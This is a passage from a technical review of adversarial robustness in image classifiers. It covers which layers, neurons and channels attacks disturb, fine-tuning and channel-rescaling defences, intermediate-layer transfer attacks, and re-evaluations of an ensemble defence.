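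If MRC(i) is computed exactly, no fine-tuning within the 10% limit can raise the loss by more than that score. Zhu and colleagues instead estimate it by attacking the images once, keeping them fixed and taking ten steps to find harmful weights. This is much faster, but the loss can rise by more than the estimate.

In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the last convolution of stage 2 had the lowest score. The most harmful change that Zhu and colleagues found there raised the loss by 0.09 and lowered robust accuracy by 2.9 points. The one they found in the first convolution of stage 4's second block raised the loss by 12.94 and lowered robust accuracy by 53 points, almost to zero.

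This order conflicts with Bakiskan and colleagues' results, in which retraining a convolution in stage 2 generally did more damage than retraining one in stage 4. Layer size may partly explain the difference. The stage 4 convolution has 16 times as many weights as the stage 2 one, so more small changes can add up in a harmful direction, as they do across the pixels of an image. Retraining a layer from scratch changes it more, but those changes aren't chosen to do harm.

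After choosing the layer, Zhu and colleagues train it for ten epochs and then mix the old and new weights of the network:

θ_α = (1 − α)θ_old + αθ_new.

They choose the α that gives the highest clean accuracy without lowering robust accuracy by more than 0.1 points. They compared the result with fine-tuning other parts of the same network, using PGD-10 at 8/255:

| Part trained on unaltered images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
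|---|---|---|
| None | 81.46% | 53.63% |
| All layers | 83.56% | 52.66% |
| Final linear layer | 83.35% | 52.75% |
| Most critical layer | 83.36% | 52.48% |
| Least critical layer | 83.44% | 53.65% |

All four versions gained about two points of clean accuracy, but only the one that fine-tuned the least critical layer did so without losing robustness. However, the rule for choosing α does not allow a larger loss, and it was clearly not enforced for the other three versions. The differences are also small. A worst-case change to the most critical layer destroys the network's robustness, while ordinary fine-tuning of that layer lowers robust accuracy by about one point. Training the two least critical layers together lowered robust accuracy to 52.47%, so layers that are dispensable individually may not be dispensable together.

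Gonçalves and colleagues later tested RiFT on their own ResNet-18, with different results. Clean accuracy rose only from 85.04% to 85.57%, but accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 44.28% to 46.21%. Mixing old and new weights is a form of weight averaging, which often improves robustness by itself, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that this may help here.

RiFT gained 1.9 points under AutoAttack by training the layer ranked least important, and CLAT gained 2.4 points by training the layer ranked most fragile. Their layer scores measure different things, so both choices could be right. But the similar gains suggest that much of the benefit comes from carefully fine-tuning a small part of the network, whichever part it is.

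### SAFER and vision transformers

Neither method works well on vision transformers. These contain several types of layer, such as attention layers and small fully connected networks, and the sizes of their outputs are not comparable. Gopal, Yang and colleagues, in *SAFER*, a 2025 conference paper, therefore replaced the criticality index with a score based on sharpness, which is how quickly the loss rises when the weights change slightly. For each layer they calculate

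‖∂L_adv/∂wᵢ‖₂,

the length of the gradient of the loss on attacked images with respect to that layer's weights, and add it up over a batch. One backward pass gives the score for every layer. A sharp layer is supposed to be prone to overfitting, because weights that fit the training images only within a narrow range tend to do worse on new ones.

Gopal and colleagues again select about 5% of the layers, repeating the selection every ten epochs, and train them with sharpness-aware minimisation. At each step, this method moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, calculates the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. This favours weights that still give a low loss when changed slightly.

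The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20. DeiT-Tiny and ViT-S are vision transformers.

| Network | Adversarial training | RiFT | CLAT | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 53.63% | 54.65% | 55.37% | 56.98% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 48.10% | 44.32% | 46.29% | 68.50% |
| ViT-S | 50.86% | 45.93% | 46.12% | 68.89% |

(The figure for RiFT on ResNet-18 is exactly one point higher than Zhu and colleagues' own, which may be a typing error.)

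The gains of 18 and 20 points on the transformers shrink under a better attack. With AutoAttack, SAFER raised DeiT-Tiny's accuracy from 43.62% to 50.12% and ViT-S's from 46.37% to 50.12%. SAFER evidently made PGD much less effective. ViT-S also shows a typical sign of gradient masking, although Gopal and colleagues conclude from their transfer tests that there is none. PGD with access to ViT-S's gradients left the model with 68.89% accuracy, while images made to fool DeiT-S, a larger version of DeiT-Tiny, left it with only 64.23%.

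In DeiT-Tiny, most of the accuracy gained under PGD came from the training method, but most of the gain under AutoAttack, the more reliable test, came from the selection of layers. When Gopal and colleagues applied the same training to random layers, accuracy under PGD rose by 17.4 points, compared with 20.4 for the selected layers, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose by only 1.8 points, compared with 6.5. For ResNet-18 they give neither an AutoAttack result nor the layers that SAFER selected, so SAFER's 1.6-point advantage over CLAT is little evidence of where that network is fragile.

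### Selecting single weights

A layer may be too large a unit to select. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, select individual weights instead. They run one epoch of adversarial training, record each weight's average gradient size, and then train only the 5% of weights with the largest averages, whichever layers they are in. Unlike CLAT, their method starts from networks that have had only standard training and have 0% robust accuracy.

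In ViT-B, a vision transformer with 85 million weights, this meant training 3.1 million. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 41.61%, compared with 41.16% from training every weight, but clean accuracy was 2.5 points lower. Training only 1% of the weights still gave 40.82% under AutoAttack. The choice of weights mattered far more than the choice of layers did in the layer experiments. Accuracy under PGD-20 was 44.41% after training the selected weights, 25.36% after training those with the largest gradients on clean images, and 11.92% after training random ones.

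The sets of weights selected for different attacks overlapped by 83% to 92%, but the selection changed during training. By the tenth epoch, only 56% of the original weights would have been selected again. Most of the experiments used transformers, but the method also seems to work for a residual network. On ResNet-50, training only the selected weights gave 49.32% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 48.95% for training all of them.

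## Sensitive filters and channels inside a layer

A layer ranking gives each layer a single score. But a convolution in stage 4 has 512 filters, and an attack may change the outputs of a few much more than the rest. Several groups have therefore examined individual filters and the channels they produce. Some call a filter together with its output channel a "neuron".

### Neuron sensitivity

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, defined a neuron's sensitivity as

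σ = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖F(xᵢ) − F(xᵢ′)‖₁ / dim F(xᵢ),

where F(xᵢ) is the neuron's output channel for image i, xᵢ′ is the attacked version of that image, N is the number of images and dim F is the number of values in the channel. This makes σ the average change per value. If an attack turns a channel's values from (1, 0, 2, 1) into (1.5, 0, 1, 1.5), the sensitivity is 2/4, or 0.5. In most of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues counted the top 10% of each layer as its sensitive neurons.

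They studied VGG-16 and Inception-v3 on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18 on 200 classes of ImageNet. None of their ResNet-18 results are for CIFAR-10.

To test whether sensitive neurons help cause the wrong answer, they used PGD to push images towards a chosen wrong class. For each neuron just before the final linear layer, they measured its contribution to that class by multiplying its output by the weight connecting it to the class. Neurons that contributed more also tended to be more sensitive. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.43 for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, it was above 0.40 for more than half of the classes. Some correlation is expected because a channel with generally large outputs tends to score highly on both measures.

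Zhang and colleagues found that the sensitive neurons in the early layers were much the same whichever wrong class the attack targeted, while those in the late layers differed by target class. This held for both VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet. They suggest that early filters respond to edges and textures, which all classes share, and that late filters respond to patterns typical of particular classes.

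They also divided each neuron's change by the size of its clean output, which gives a perturbation-to-signal ratio for a single channel. In a standard VGG-16 attacked at 8/255, the average ratio was 1.88 after the last convolution and 15.83 after the ReLU that follows it. From such jumps they concluded that ReLUs amplify the perturbation. But a ReLU can't move two numbers further apart, so the ratio must rise because the clean signal shrinks. Suppose an attack changes a channel's values from (−3, 0.1) to (−1, 1.1). The total change is 3 and the clean size is 3.1, so the ratio is 0.97. After the ReLU, the values go from (0, 0.1) to (0, 1.1). The change falls to 1, but the clean size falls to 0.1, so the ratio rises to 10.

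### Suppressing and stabilising sensitive neurons

Zhang and colleagues tested the role of sensitive neurons, the ones an attack changes most, in a standard VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. They multiplied these neurons' outputs by a factor below 1, and in a comparison network they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen other neurons. With a factor of 0.95, both networks had similar accuracy on clean images, but the one with weakened sensitive neurons resisted attacks better. With a factor of about 0.7, that network could no longer classify even clean images, while the comparison network still could. The network therefore also needs its sensitive neurons for ordinary images, and a defender can't simply remove them.

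A gentler approach is to train the network to keep these neurons stable. Zhang and colleagues did this by adding the neurons' change under attack to the adversarial training loss. The table gives the results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD at 8/255.

| Neurons stabilised | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (adversarial training only) | 85.1% | 37.4% |
| Most sensitive 10% | 86.0% | 39.6% |
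| All | 85.2% | 37.9% |
| Random 10% | 83.5% | 35.5% |

Choosing the sensitive neurons gave about four points more accuracy than choosing neurons at random. The improvement over plain adversarial training was 2.2 points. It was almost as large under an attack that uses no gradients (42.6% to 44.5%), so gradient masking probably does not explain it. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, accuracy under PGD rose from 11.4% to 13.0%.

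The method worked best on late layers. In VGG-16, Zhang and colleagues froze the first seven convolutions, apparently with their weights from standard training, and trained only the rest. The early neurons stayed as sensitive as before, yet the network was more robust than one with adversarial training in every layer. This conflicts with Bakiskan and colleagues' finding that training failed in VGG when the first four convolutions were frozen with weights from standard training. One difference is that Bakiskan and colleagues restarted the later layers from random weights, while Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned layers that were already trained.

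### Fragile filters in the first convolution

A filter can also count as fragile because the network depends on it. *Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (2022) applied this idea to the first convolution of ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, using CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The procedure has four steps:

1. Remove one filter, measure the network's accuracy on clean images, and put the filter back.
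2. Repeat this for every filter in the layer and average the accuracies.
3. Call a filter fragile if removing it leaves accuracy below this average, and null if it leaves accuracy above it.
4. Attack each test image with FGSM and compare the average change in the outputs of the fragile filters with that of the null filters.

The first step is a form of dropout, which switches off parts of a network. In a ResNet-50, 37% of the filters were fragile. On about 89% of the images, their outputs changed more on average than those of the null filters. The paper reports this result once for a network trained on MNIST for 10 epochs and once for a network trained on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs, so it is unclear which dataset it belongs to. On CIFAR-10, the number of fragile filters rose from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 to ResNet-101.

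The 37% is not very informative by itself, because some filters will fall below the average in any network unless all filters matter equally. The 89% is how often the fragile group changed more, so the difference on each image could be small.

It may also reflect the size of the weights, which the comparison did not correct for. Doubling a filter's weights doubles the change in its output, although the batch normalisation that follows removes the difference.

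The experiments cover only one layer and one weak attack. The networks were also poor classifiers by current standards, with ResNet-50 reaching 75.87% clean accuracy after 100 epochs on CIFAR-10. A filter that matters for clean images does not necessarily matter more for attacked ones. *Fragility, Robustness and Antifragility in Deep Learning* (2023) addresses this by filtering out parameters of ResNet-18 and comparing the effects on clean and adversarial accuracy. It calls parameters "targeted" based on the difference between the two effects.

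### Which channels an attack activates

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) examined the 512 channel averages that enter ResNet-18's final linear layer. In a network with standard training on CIFAR-10, images attacked with PGD-20 produced larger averages than clean images did. The attacked images also activated the channels more evenly. Channels that clean images of a class rarely activated became active often, while some that they usually activated became active less often. Adversarial training largely removed the difference in size, but attacked images still activated many channels that clean images seldom activated.

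Yan, Zhang and colleagues (*CIFS*, 2021) sorted the same 512 channels by their weight in the final linear layer, which determines whether a channel counts for or against a class. In a standard ResNet-18, clean images mainly activated channels that counted for the correct class, while attacked images increased the activation of channels that counted against it. Even after adversarial training, about 150 of the channels that counted against the correct class were still much more active on attacked images than on clean ones.

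Under PGD-20, the adversarially trained network was 69.0% accurate on automobiles but only 16.7% accurate on cats. For automobiles, but not for cats, the most active channels were usually those with the largest weights for that class. Yan and colleagues took this to mean that matching channel activations more closely to these weights would improve robustness. The difference between the classes could equally arise because cats are harder to tell from other animals.

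### Defences that rescale channels

These observations led to modules that strengthen some channels and weaken others. Bai and colleagues' channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS) attaches a small linear classifier to a layer. The classifier learns one weight for each channel and class, and the network multiplies every channel by its weight for the image's class. If the weights for "cat" are 0.9 for one channel and 0.1 for another, the second channel shrinks to a tenth of its original value. The module uses the correct class during training but the small classifier's prediction in normal use, so an attack that makes this prediction wrong also makes the module strengthen the wrong channels.

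Yan and colleagues objected that Bai and colleagues had not shown that CAS suppresses the channels it is meant to suppress. Their method, CIFS, uses the highest-scoring classes instead of only the top one, in case the top one is wrong. It calculates how each channel affects these scores and reduces channels with a negative effect to almost nothing. They reported a gain of four points for ResNet-18 under 100-step PGD.

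Gonçalves and colleagues retested both methods in June 2026 on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and neither improved robustness. They compared both with their rescaling module, activation amplification and attenuation (A3). The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. MART is a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones.

| Training | No module | CAS | CIFS | A3 |
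|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 44.28% | 43.40% | 43.65% | 47.28% |
| TRADES | 46.98% | 45.12% | 45.39% | 49.27% |
| MART | 45.88% | 43.75% | 44.06% | 47.29% |

With plain adversarial training, CAS raised accuracy under PGD-20 by 0.9 points and CIFS raised it by 2.2 points. They apparently made PGD less effective without making the network more robust.

A3 sits after stage 4 and works as follows:

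1. A small learned layer reads the channel averages and selects some of the channels.
2. The module adds up the absolute values of all the features (s₁) and those of the selected channels only (s₂), and computes f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁).
3. It multiplies the selected channels by 1 − f and the others by f.

If s₁ is 1,000 and s₂ is 500, f is 0.90, so the module weakens the selected channels to a tenth of their size and the others to nine tenths. During training, it also produces an amplified version by multiplying the selected channels by 1 + f and the others by 2 − f. An extra loss term penalises the network whenever the weakened version of an attacked image has a higher loss than the amplified version.

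Gonçalves and colleagues also changed what the module does in a network that they had already trained with it:

| Treatment of the features after stage 4 | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled as designed | 84.37% | 58.66% | 47.28% |
| Left unchanged | 85.11% | 51.56% | 46.72% |
| Selected channels removed | 85.04% | 51.02% | 46.55% |
| All other channels removed | 32.40% | 19.65% | 15.13% |

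Switching the module off lowers accuracy by seven points under PGD-20 but only 0.6 under AutoAttack. Most of the three-point gain over plain adversarial training therefore comes from how the network was trained rather than from rescaling its features afterwards. Removing the selected channels completely also makes almost no difference, so attacks on this network can't work mainly through those channels.

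The module's best position also depends on the attack. Under PGD-20, accuracy was 58.66% with the module after stage 4 and 52.12% with it after stage 1, and Gonçalves and colleagues concluded that it works best in late layers. Under AutoAttack, the two positions gave almost the same accuracy, 47.28% and 47.02%.

Finally, they compared the average sizes of the features after stage 4. Without the module, clean and attacked images had similar distributions. Bai and colleagues had found larger features for attacked images, but also that adversarial training narrows the gap, and this network was probably adversarially trained, like the paper's other baselines. Similar sizes don't mean that the same channels are active. If an attack changes two channels from (4, 1) to (1, 4), the distribution of sizes stays the same, but the evidence for the class may have reversed. In the network with A3, attacked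 images produced an additional group of weak features, which the module then reduced almost to zero.

### Damaged weights are a different problem

Some studies call a part of the network vulnerable because accuracy falls when its weights change. This differs from sensitivity to changed pixels. In the weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, changing the input x₁ by d changes the result by w₁d, while changing the weight w₁ by d changes it by x₁d. With weights of (10, 0.1) and inputs of (0.1, 10), the result is more sensitive to the first input than to the second, but the reverse is true for the weights.

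Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, altered individual weights of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, without using adversarial images. Adding a fixed amount to the largest 10% of weights lowered accuracy by 45 points, and subtracting it lowered accuracy by 38, compared with 6 and 7 points for a random 10%. Multiplying or dividing the largest weights lowered accuracy even more, but these operations also change large weights more than small ones. The weights were ranked across the whole network, and layers with few channels usually start training with larger weights, so the top 10% probably includes a much greater share of the weights in the early layers than of those in stage 4. Part of the drop in accuracy may therefore be due to which layers were altered rather than to the size of the weights.

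In *RAPID-DNN*, Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2026) studied hardware faults, such as those caused by unstable voltage or ageing chips. They flipped random bits in the weights or outputs of one layer at a time and measured the loss of accuracy on 512 ImageNet images. In ResNet-18, faults in the stem lowered accuracy by 39.25 points on average. The next largest losses, 15.89 and 12.70 points, came from faults in the first convolutions of the two blocks in stage 1. The ranking depended on the architecture. The most vulnerable layer was the final one in VGG-16 and one further inside the network in MobileNetV2.

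The stem also ranks first in Bakiskan and colleagues' study, where retraining it reduced robustness the most. But a random fault, unlike an adversarial perturbation, is unrelated to the image and can be very large, since one flipped bit may reverse a number's sign. Affecting 1% of a layer's outputs also produces about 8,000 wrong values per ImageNet image in the stem, but only about 250 in a stage 4 convolution. Debnath and colleagues explicitly exclude adversarial images from their study, so the 39.25 points are no evidence of which layers such images disrupt.

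## Attacks and defences that use intermediate layers

An attacker with access to a network's weights can choose pixel changes for their effect on a hidden layer rather than on the class scores. A defender can also use a hidden layer, by predicting the class from it instead of from the last layer. Experiments with both methods give further evidence about what happens inside a network under attack.

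### Transfer between networks

A perturbation transfers if an attacker computes it on one network, the source, and it also fools another, the target.

*Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2018) measured transfer from ResNet-18 to three other networks on CIFAR-10. The attack was 20 steps of I-FGSM, which is PGD without the random start, with a maximum perturbation of about 3.8/255. All four networks classified about 95% of the clean images correctly. The attack reduced accuracy to 3.3% on ResNet-18, 44.4% on SENet-18, 45.8% on DenseNet-121 and 58.6% on GoogLeNet. Much of the perturbation's effect therefore depended on details of ResNet-18 that the other networks did not share.

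### The intermediate level attack

The intermediate level attack, which enlarges a perturbation's effect on one hidden layer of the source, works like this in the version that Huang published in 2019:

1. Run an ordinary attack for ten steps to get an altered image x′.
2. Choose a layer l and record how its features changed: v = F_l(x′) − F_l(x).
3. Start again from the clean image and take ten steps that increase (F_l(x″) − F_l(x)) · v, while keeping x″ within the pixel budget.

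The product in step 3 is large if the new change in the features is large and points roughly the same way as v. Suppose v is (3, 4). Repeating v scores 25. A change of (9, 2) scores 35, although its direction is somewhat different, and (−8, 6) scores 0 because it is at right angles to v. The attack therefore gives up some of the original direction for a larger change. This is possible because perturbations of equal size in the pixels can have very different sizes in the features. The attack could not gain much this way in the pixels, where the budget limits the size of the change.

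The table gives the accuracy of the three target networks under attacks aimed at different layers of ResNet-18. The figures are from the 2018 version, which scores size and direction separately. For stage 3, the 2019 version gives nearly the same results.

| Layer of ResNet-18 | SENet-18 | DenseNet-121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem, convolution | 34.7% | 36.9% | 44.5% |
| Stem, batch normalisation | 36.5% | 38.5% | 46.0% |
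| Stage 1 | 42.6% | 43.8% | 51.1% |
| Stage 2 | 34.7% | 35.0% | 43.8% |
| Stage 3 | 27.4% | 27.4% | 36.1% |
| Stage 4 | 42.4% | 43.2% | 57.0% |
| Final linear layer | 43.4% | 44.9% | 58.0% |
| None (20 steps of I-FGSM) | 44.4% | 45.8% | 58.6% |

Attacks aimed at stage 3 lowered accuracy by 17 to 23 points more than the ordinary attack did, while those aimed at stage 4 lowered it by only about two points more. Huang gained only 3 to 7 points over I-FGSM with momentum, which averages the gradients of successive steps and already transfers better than the ordinary attack.

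An attacker who can't test the target needs another way to choose the layer. Under Huang's rule, the attacker tries each candidate layer in turn and measures, at every layer of the network, the ratio of the size of the new change to that of the guide v. The ratio usually peaks at the layer under attack, and the attacker chooses the latest layer that still has a peak. For ResNet-18 this is stage 3. For GoogLeNet, the layer chosen this way was up to 1.3 points worse than the best one when the guide came from I-FGSM.

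Huang also compared the intermediate level attack on ImageNet with TAP, an attack that enlarges the change at all layers together. In the conference paper, Inception-v4 kept 36.3% accuracy under TAP and 15.2% under the intermediate level attack. Huang later corrected an error in how the images were normalised, which changed the figures to 21.5% and 16.3% and reduced the advantage of concentrating on one layer from 21 percentage points to 5.

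### Why a middle layer transfers best

Huang and colleagues first suggested that networks learn similar simple features but diverge at some depth, so the best target is the last layer whose features other networks share. To test this, they targeted each of the 256 channels in stage 3 separately. Perturbations transferred better to GoogLeNet when the channel's values varied more across the dataset. They interpreted this to mean that such channels carry more of the information that networks share, but a channel that varies more may simply have a larger influence on later layers.

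The 2019 version explains the peak by three effects:

- In later layers, the guide v lies closer to a direction that fools many networks. Huang estimated this direction with a perturbation that fooled all four networks.
- Fewer ReLUs remain after a later layer, so a straight push in its features predicts the effect on the output better.
- Very close to the output, the source's own decision boundary becomes exactly flat, while the boundary that other networks would agree on does not. A push that suits the source then suits the others less.

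The first two effects favour late layers, but the third counts against the last ones. To test the first, Huang used as the guide the perturbation that fooled all four networks. As expected, this improved transfer a lot when the attack aimed at early layers and little when it aimed at late ones. To test the third, Huang added three linear layers near the end of ResNet-18. Transfer deteriorated less towards the output when ReLUs followed the added layers. These experiments support the explanation but do not show that the same stage should be best in every network.

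*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) found that the second stage of these two-stage attacks inevitably drifts away from the guide, which can weaken the result. It replaced the two stages with one that looks for a large change and a harmful direction at the same time. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack* (2020) extended another single-layer attack to several layers.

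### Imitating another image's features

The intermediate level attack only tries to cause an error. Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, wanted the target network to choose a particular wrong class. Their activation attack takes an image t of that class and looks for the perturbation that minimises

‖F_L(x + δ) − F_L(t)‖,

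the distance between the two images' features at layer L. To turn a frog into a truck, for example, it makes the frog's features at that layer as similar as possible to those of one particular truck.

The attack did more than 30% better on measures of targeted success than methods that had won attack competitions. How well it transferred depended on the choice of layer L, and the pattern across layers was similar whichever network was the target. Inkawhich and colleagues concluded that well-trained networks represent abstract properties of an image in similar ways. Their source networks were DenseNet-121 and VGG-19, so the results do not show which layer of ResNet-18 would work best.

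A single image of a truck does not represent the whole class well. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a later attack that learns how a whole class's features are distributed at several layers, then moves the image towards that distribution.

### Gradients through the shortcuts

An attacker can also improve transfer without choosing a layer at all. *Skip Connections Matter*, which introduced the skip gradient method, changes how the attacker computes the gradient in a residual network. (Skip connection is another name for a shortcut.) As shown earlier, a block that computes x + g(x) multiplies the gradient by a matrix I + G, where I comes from the shortcut and G from the convolutions. *Skip Connections Matter* (2020) replaces this with

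I + γG,

where γ is between 0 and 1. The network still classifies images in the usual way, and only the attacker's gradient changes. A route through the convolutions of k blocks now counts γᵏ times as much as before. If γ is 0.5, the route through the convolutions of all eight blocks of ResNet-18 has 1/256 of its normal weight.

This greatly improved transfer in almost all cases. The targets included ResNets, DenseNets, Inception networks and adversarially trained networks. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024) extended the work and showed the role of shortcuts by testing perturbations made on ResNet-18 against VGG-19, using ImageNet.

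*Skip Connections Matter* calls the effect a security weakness of shortcuts. The weakness mainly concerns other networks that an attacker can fool with adversarial examples made using a ResNet. The effect does not show that shortcuts make the ResNet itself easier to fool, since PGD with the ordinary gradient already reduces a standard ResNet-18 to zero accuracy.

### Recent work on the best layer

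Recent studies agree that hidden layers are good targets but disagree on which layer is best. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reviewed and re-tested many attacks. It found that when the attacker wanted a particular wrong class, changing intermediate features consistently worked better than changing the class scores. It attributes this to information in those features that different architectures share.

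According to *NAT* (2025), the choice of layer is critical, and the best layer depends on the source network. The paper also found that attacks that use an image generator to enlarge the change in a whole layer mostly disturbed a few neurons, all related to one concept, and produced nearly the same pattern for every image. *NAT* therefore targets individual neurons.

*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) attacks models that combine images and text. It uses several source networks and selects layers separately in each one by comparing the layers' gradients with that of the whole attack, rather than fixing the layer in advance. In *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* (2025), attacks on three-dimensional point clouds transferred best from the Conv2 layer. None of these studies repeats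 Huang's experiment on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, so stage 3 remains the best-supported choice for that case.

Reported transfer rates also depend heavily on the source and target models. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) measured a recent attack, P2FA, with ResNet-50 as the source. The attack fooled ResNet-50 on every image, but ConvNeXt-B on 41.0%, Swin-B on 33.4% and ViT-B on 16.2%. With the same settings, a different source could produce high transfer rates, so a high rate does not necessarily mean the attack is better.

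### Hidden features in a white-box attack

*LAFEAT* uses hidden layers against a network whose weights the attacker knows. The attack has four steps:

1. Freeze the defended network and train a small classifier on the output of each residual block. The classifier averages each channel over all positions and computes ten weighted sums.
2. Find the block whose classifier helps the attack most. In most of the defended networks this was the last block but one.
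3. Combine that classifier's scores z_h with the network's own scores z_o: z = βz_h/σ_h + (1 − β)z_o/σ_o.
4. Follow the gradient of the usual loss for z, and repeat the attack with several values of β and with each wrong class as the target.

Here σ is the gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong one. Dividing the scores by σ keeps the gradient from vanishing when the network is very confident. For example, with scores of 40, 10 and 0, the gap is 30 and the wrong classes have a total probability of about 10⁻¹³. Dividing by 30 gives scores of 1.33, 0.33 and 0, which raises that probability to 39%. If the hidden classifier is already wrong, the attack targets only the output.

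*LAFEAT* compared the attack with AutoAttack on 20 defended CIFAR-10 networks, nearly all at 8/255. The table shows the accuracy of six of them under attack.

| Defence | AutoAttack | LAFEAT | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 53.08% | 52.94% | 0.14 |
| Fast adversarial training | 43.41% | 43.27% | 0.14 |
| Feature scattering | 36.64% | 35.94% | 0.70 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 36.45% | 35.14% | 1.31 |
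| Stylised adversarial defence | 13.42% | 11.09% | 2.33 |
| Manifold regularisation | 1.35% | 0.21% | 1.14 |

Hidden features explain only part of even these small differences, because LAFEAT also uses a new loss and a different step-size schedule. The attack beat AutoAttack on 9 of 14 defences without hidden features and on all 14 with them. In a separate test that isolated their effect on a WideResNet with ordinary adversarial training, accuracy was 41.21% when the attack used only the output and 41.05% when it also used hidden features. Their main benefit was speed, since LAFEAT often needed far fewer steps than PGD or APGD-DLR.

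The weaker defences show why hidden features can help an attack. The network with manifold regularisation kept 77.68% accuracy under PGD but almost none under AutoAttack, a clear case of gradient masking. *LAFEAT* found that attacking a hidden classifier alone could fool the final output of such networks much more often than PGD did. The hidden classifier provides a useful gradient where the output does not, so its success is evidence that the output gradient is misleading, and not necessarily that the layer is at fault.

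*Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) concluded that hidden layers stay highly vulnerable even after adversarial training, but its attack through a hidden layer performed only about as well as PGD. A layer may be highly sensitive to changes in its input features that no permitted change to the pixels can produce.

### Why a hidden classifier can stay correct

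An attack on the network's final output changes the hidden features in whatever way most affects the later layers. A classifier attached to a hidden layer weights those features differently, and the attack is not optimized to change that classifier's prediction.

Suppose an image of a cat has hidden features a = 2 and b = 1. A hidden classifier computes a + b, the rest of the network computes a + 5b, and each outputs "cat" if its result is positive. An attacker can move the features by a distance of 2.2.

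| Attack aimed at | Features | Hidden classifier | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean image) | (2, 1) | 3.0, cat | 7.0, cat |
| Output | (1.57, −1.16) | 0.4, cat | −4.2, dog |
| Hidden classifier | (0.44, −0.56) | −0.1, dog | −2.3, dog |

The hidden classifier survives the attack on the output but not the one aimed at itself, which in this example fools both.

Real networks can show less overlap than this. In ResNet-152, an attack on one layer has little effect on the others. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) calls this adversarial layer de-correlation.

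*LAFEAT* reports a contrary example, in which an attack on the 17th convolution of a standard WideResNet scrambled the features throughout the network and made the final answers wrong. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's network was much deeper, was pretrained on ImageNet and received enlarged images, so their result may not hold for ResNet-18.

### An ensemble of hidden layers

If no single perturbation could fool all the layers, a defender could let them vote. Fort and Lakshminarayanan built such a defence, without adversarial training, from three parts:

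- The network receives four versions of each image, at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, with random noise, small shifts and changes of colour and contrast.
- A linear classifier at each layer produces its own class scores.
- A rule called CrossMax combines these scores so that one very confident classifier cannot decide the result.

CrossMax first subtracts each classifier's highest score from all its scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from all the scores for that class. It then ranks the classes by their median score or, in the ensemble of layers, by their third-highest score. Suppose three classifiers score "cat" and "dog" as (5, 3), (4, 3) and (0, 20), and an attack caused the last pair of scores. Averaging would select "dog", with 8.7 against 3 for "cat". The first subtraction changes the scores to (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−20, 0), and the second leaves them unchanged.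 The medians are then 0 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", so CrossMax selects "cat".

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 71.88% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for three combined ResNet-152 ensembles, but the hidden layers were only one source of this robustness. A single network with the four image sizes had 41.44%, and adding the votes of its hidden layers raised this to 53.12%. In an earlier test without the extra image sizes, the votes kept some accuracy up to 5/255, while the last layer alone lost it at around 3/255.

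They also trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, which had 76.94% clean and 64.06% robust accuracy. But they also list its accuracy as 51.56% under the first of two attacks and 44.53% under the second. The 64.06% figure apparently comes from showing the attacked images to the network again with new random noise. An attacker who could try the same image repeatedly would reduce accuracy below 64.06%.

### Attacking the whole ensemble

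Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, attacked the whole defence at once. They trained a ResNet-152 with the published code and tested it on 100 CIFAR-10 images with perturbations of up to 8/255. The larger networks that produced the 71.88% result were not public.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
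| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, but computed with average scores instead of CrossMax | 32.6% |
| Also averaging gradients over the random changes | 27.5% |
| Also more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |
| Best result of this attack and a similar one based on APGD | 10.9% |

Leaving out CrossMax while computing the perturbation improved the attack more than any other change. The attacker perturbed images to fool an ensemble that averaged its layers' scores, then gave those images to the real defence. This works because CrossMax hides useful gradients but does not remove the harmful perturbations. The attacker similarly dealt with the noise by averaging over up to 100 random versions of each image.

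Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the original test was strong enough to detect a failure. They modified the network so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, but the original attack found one only 60% of the time.

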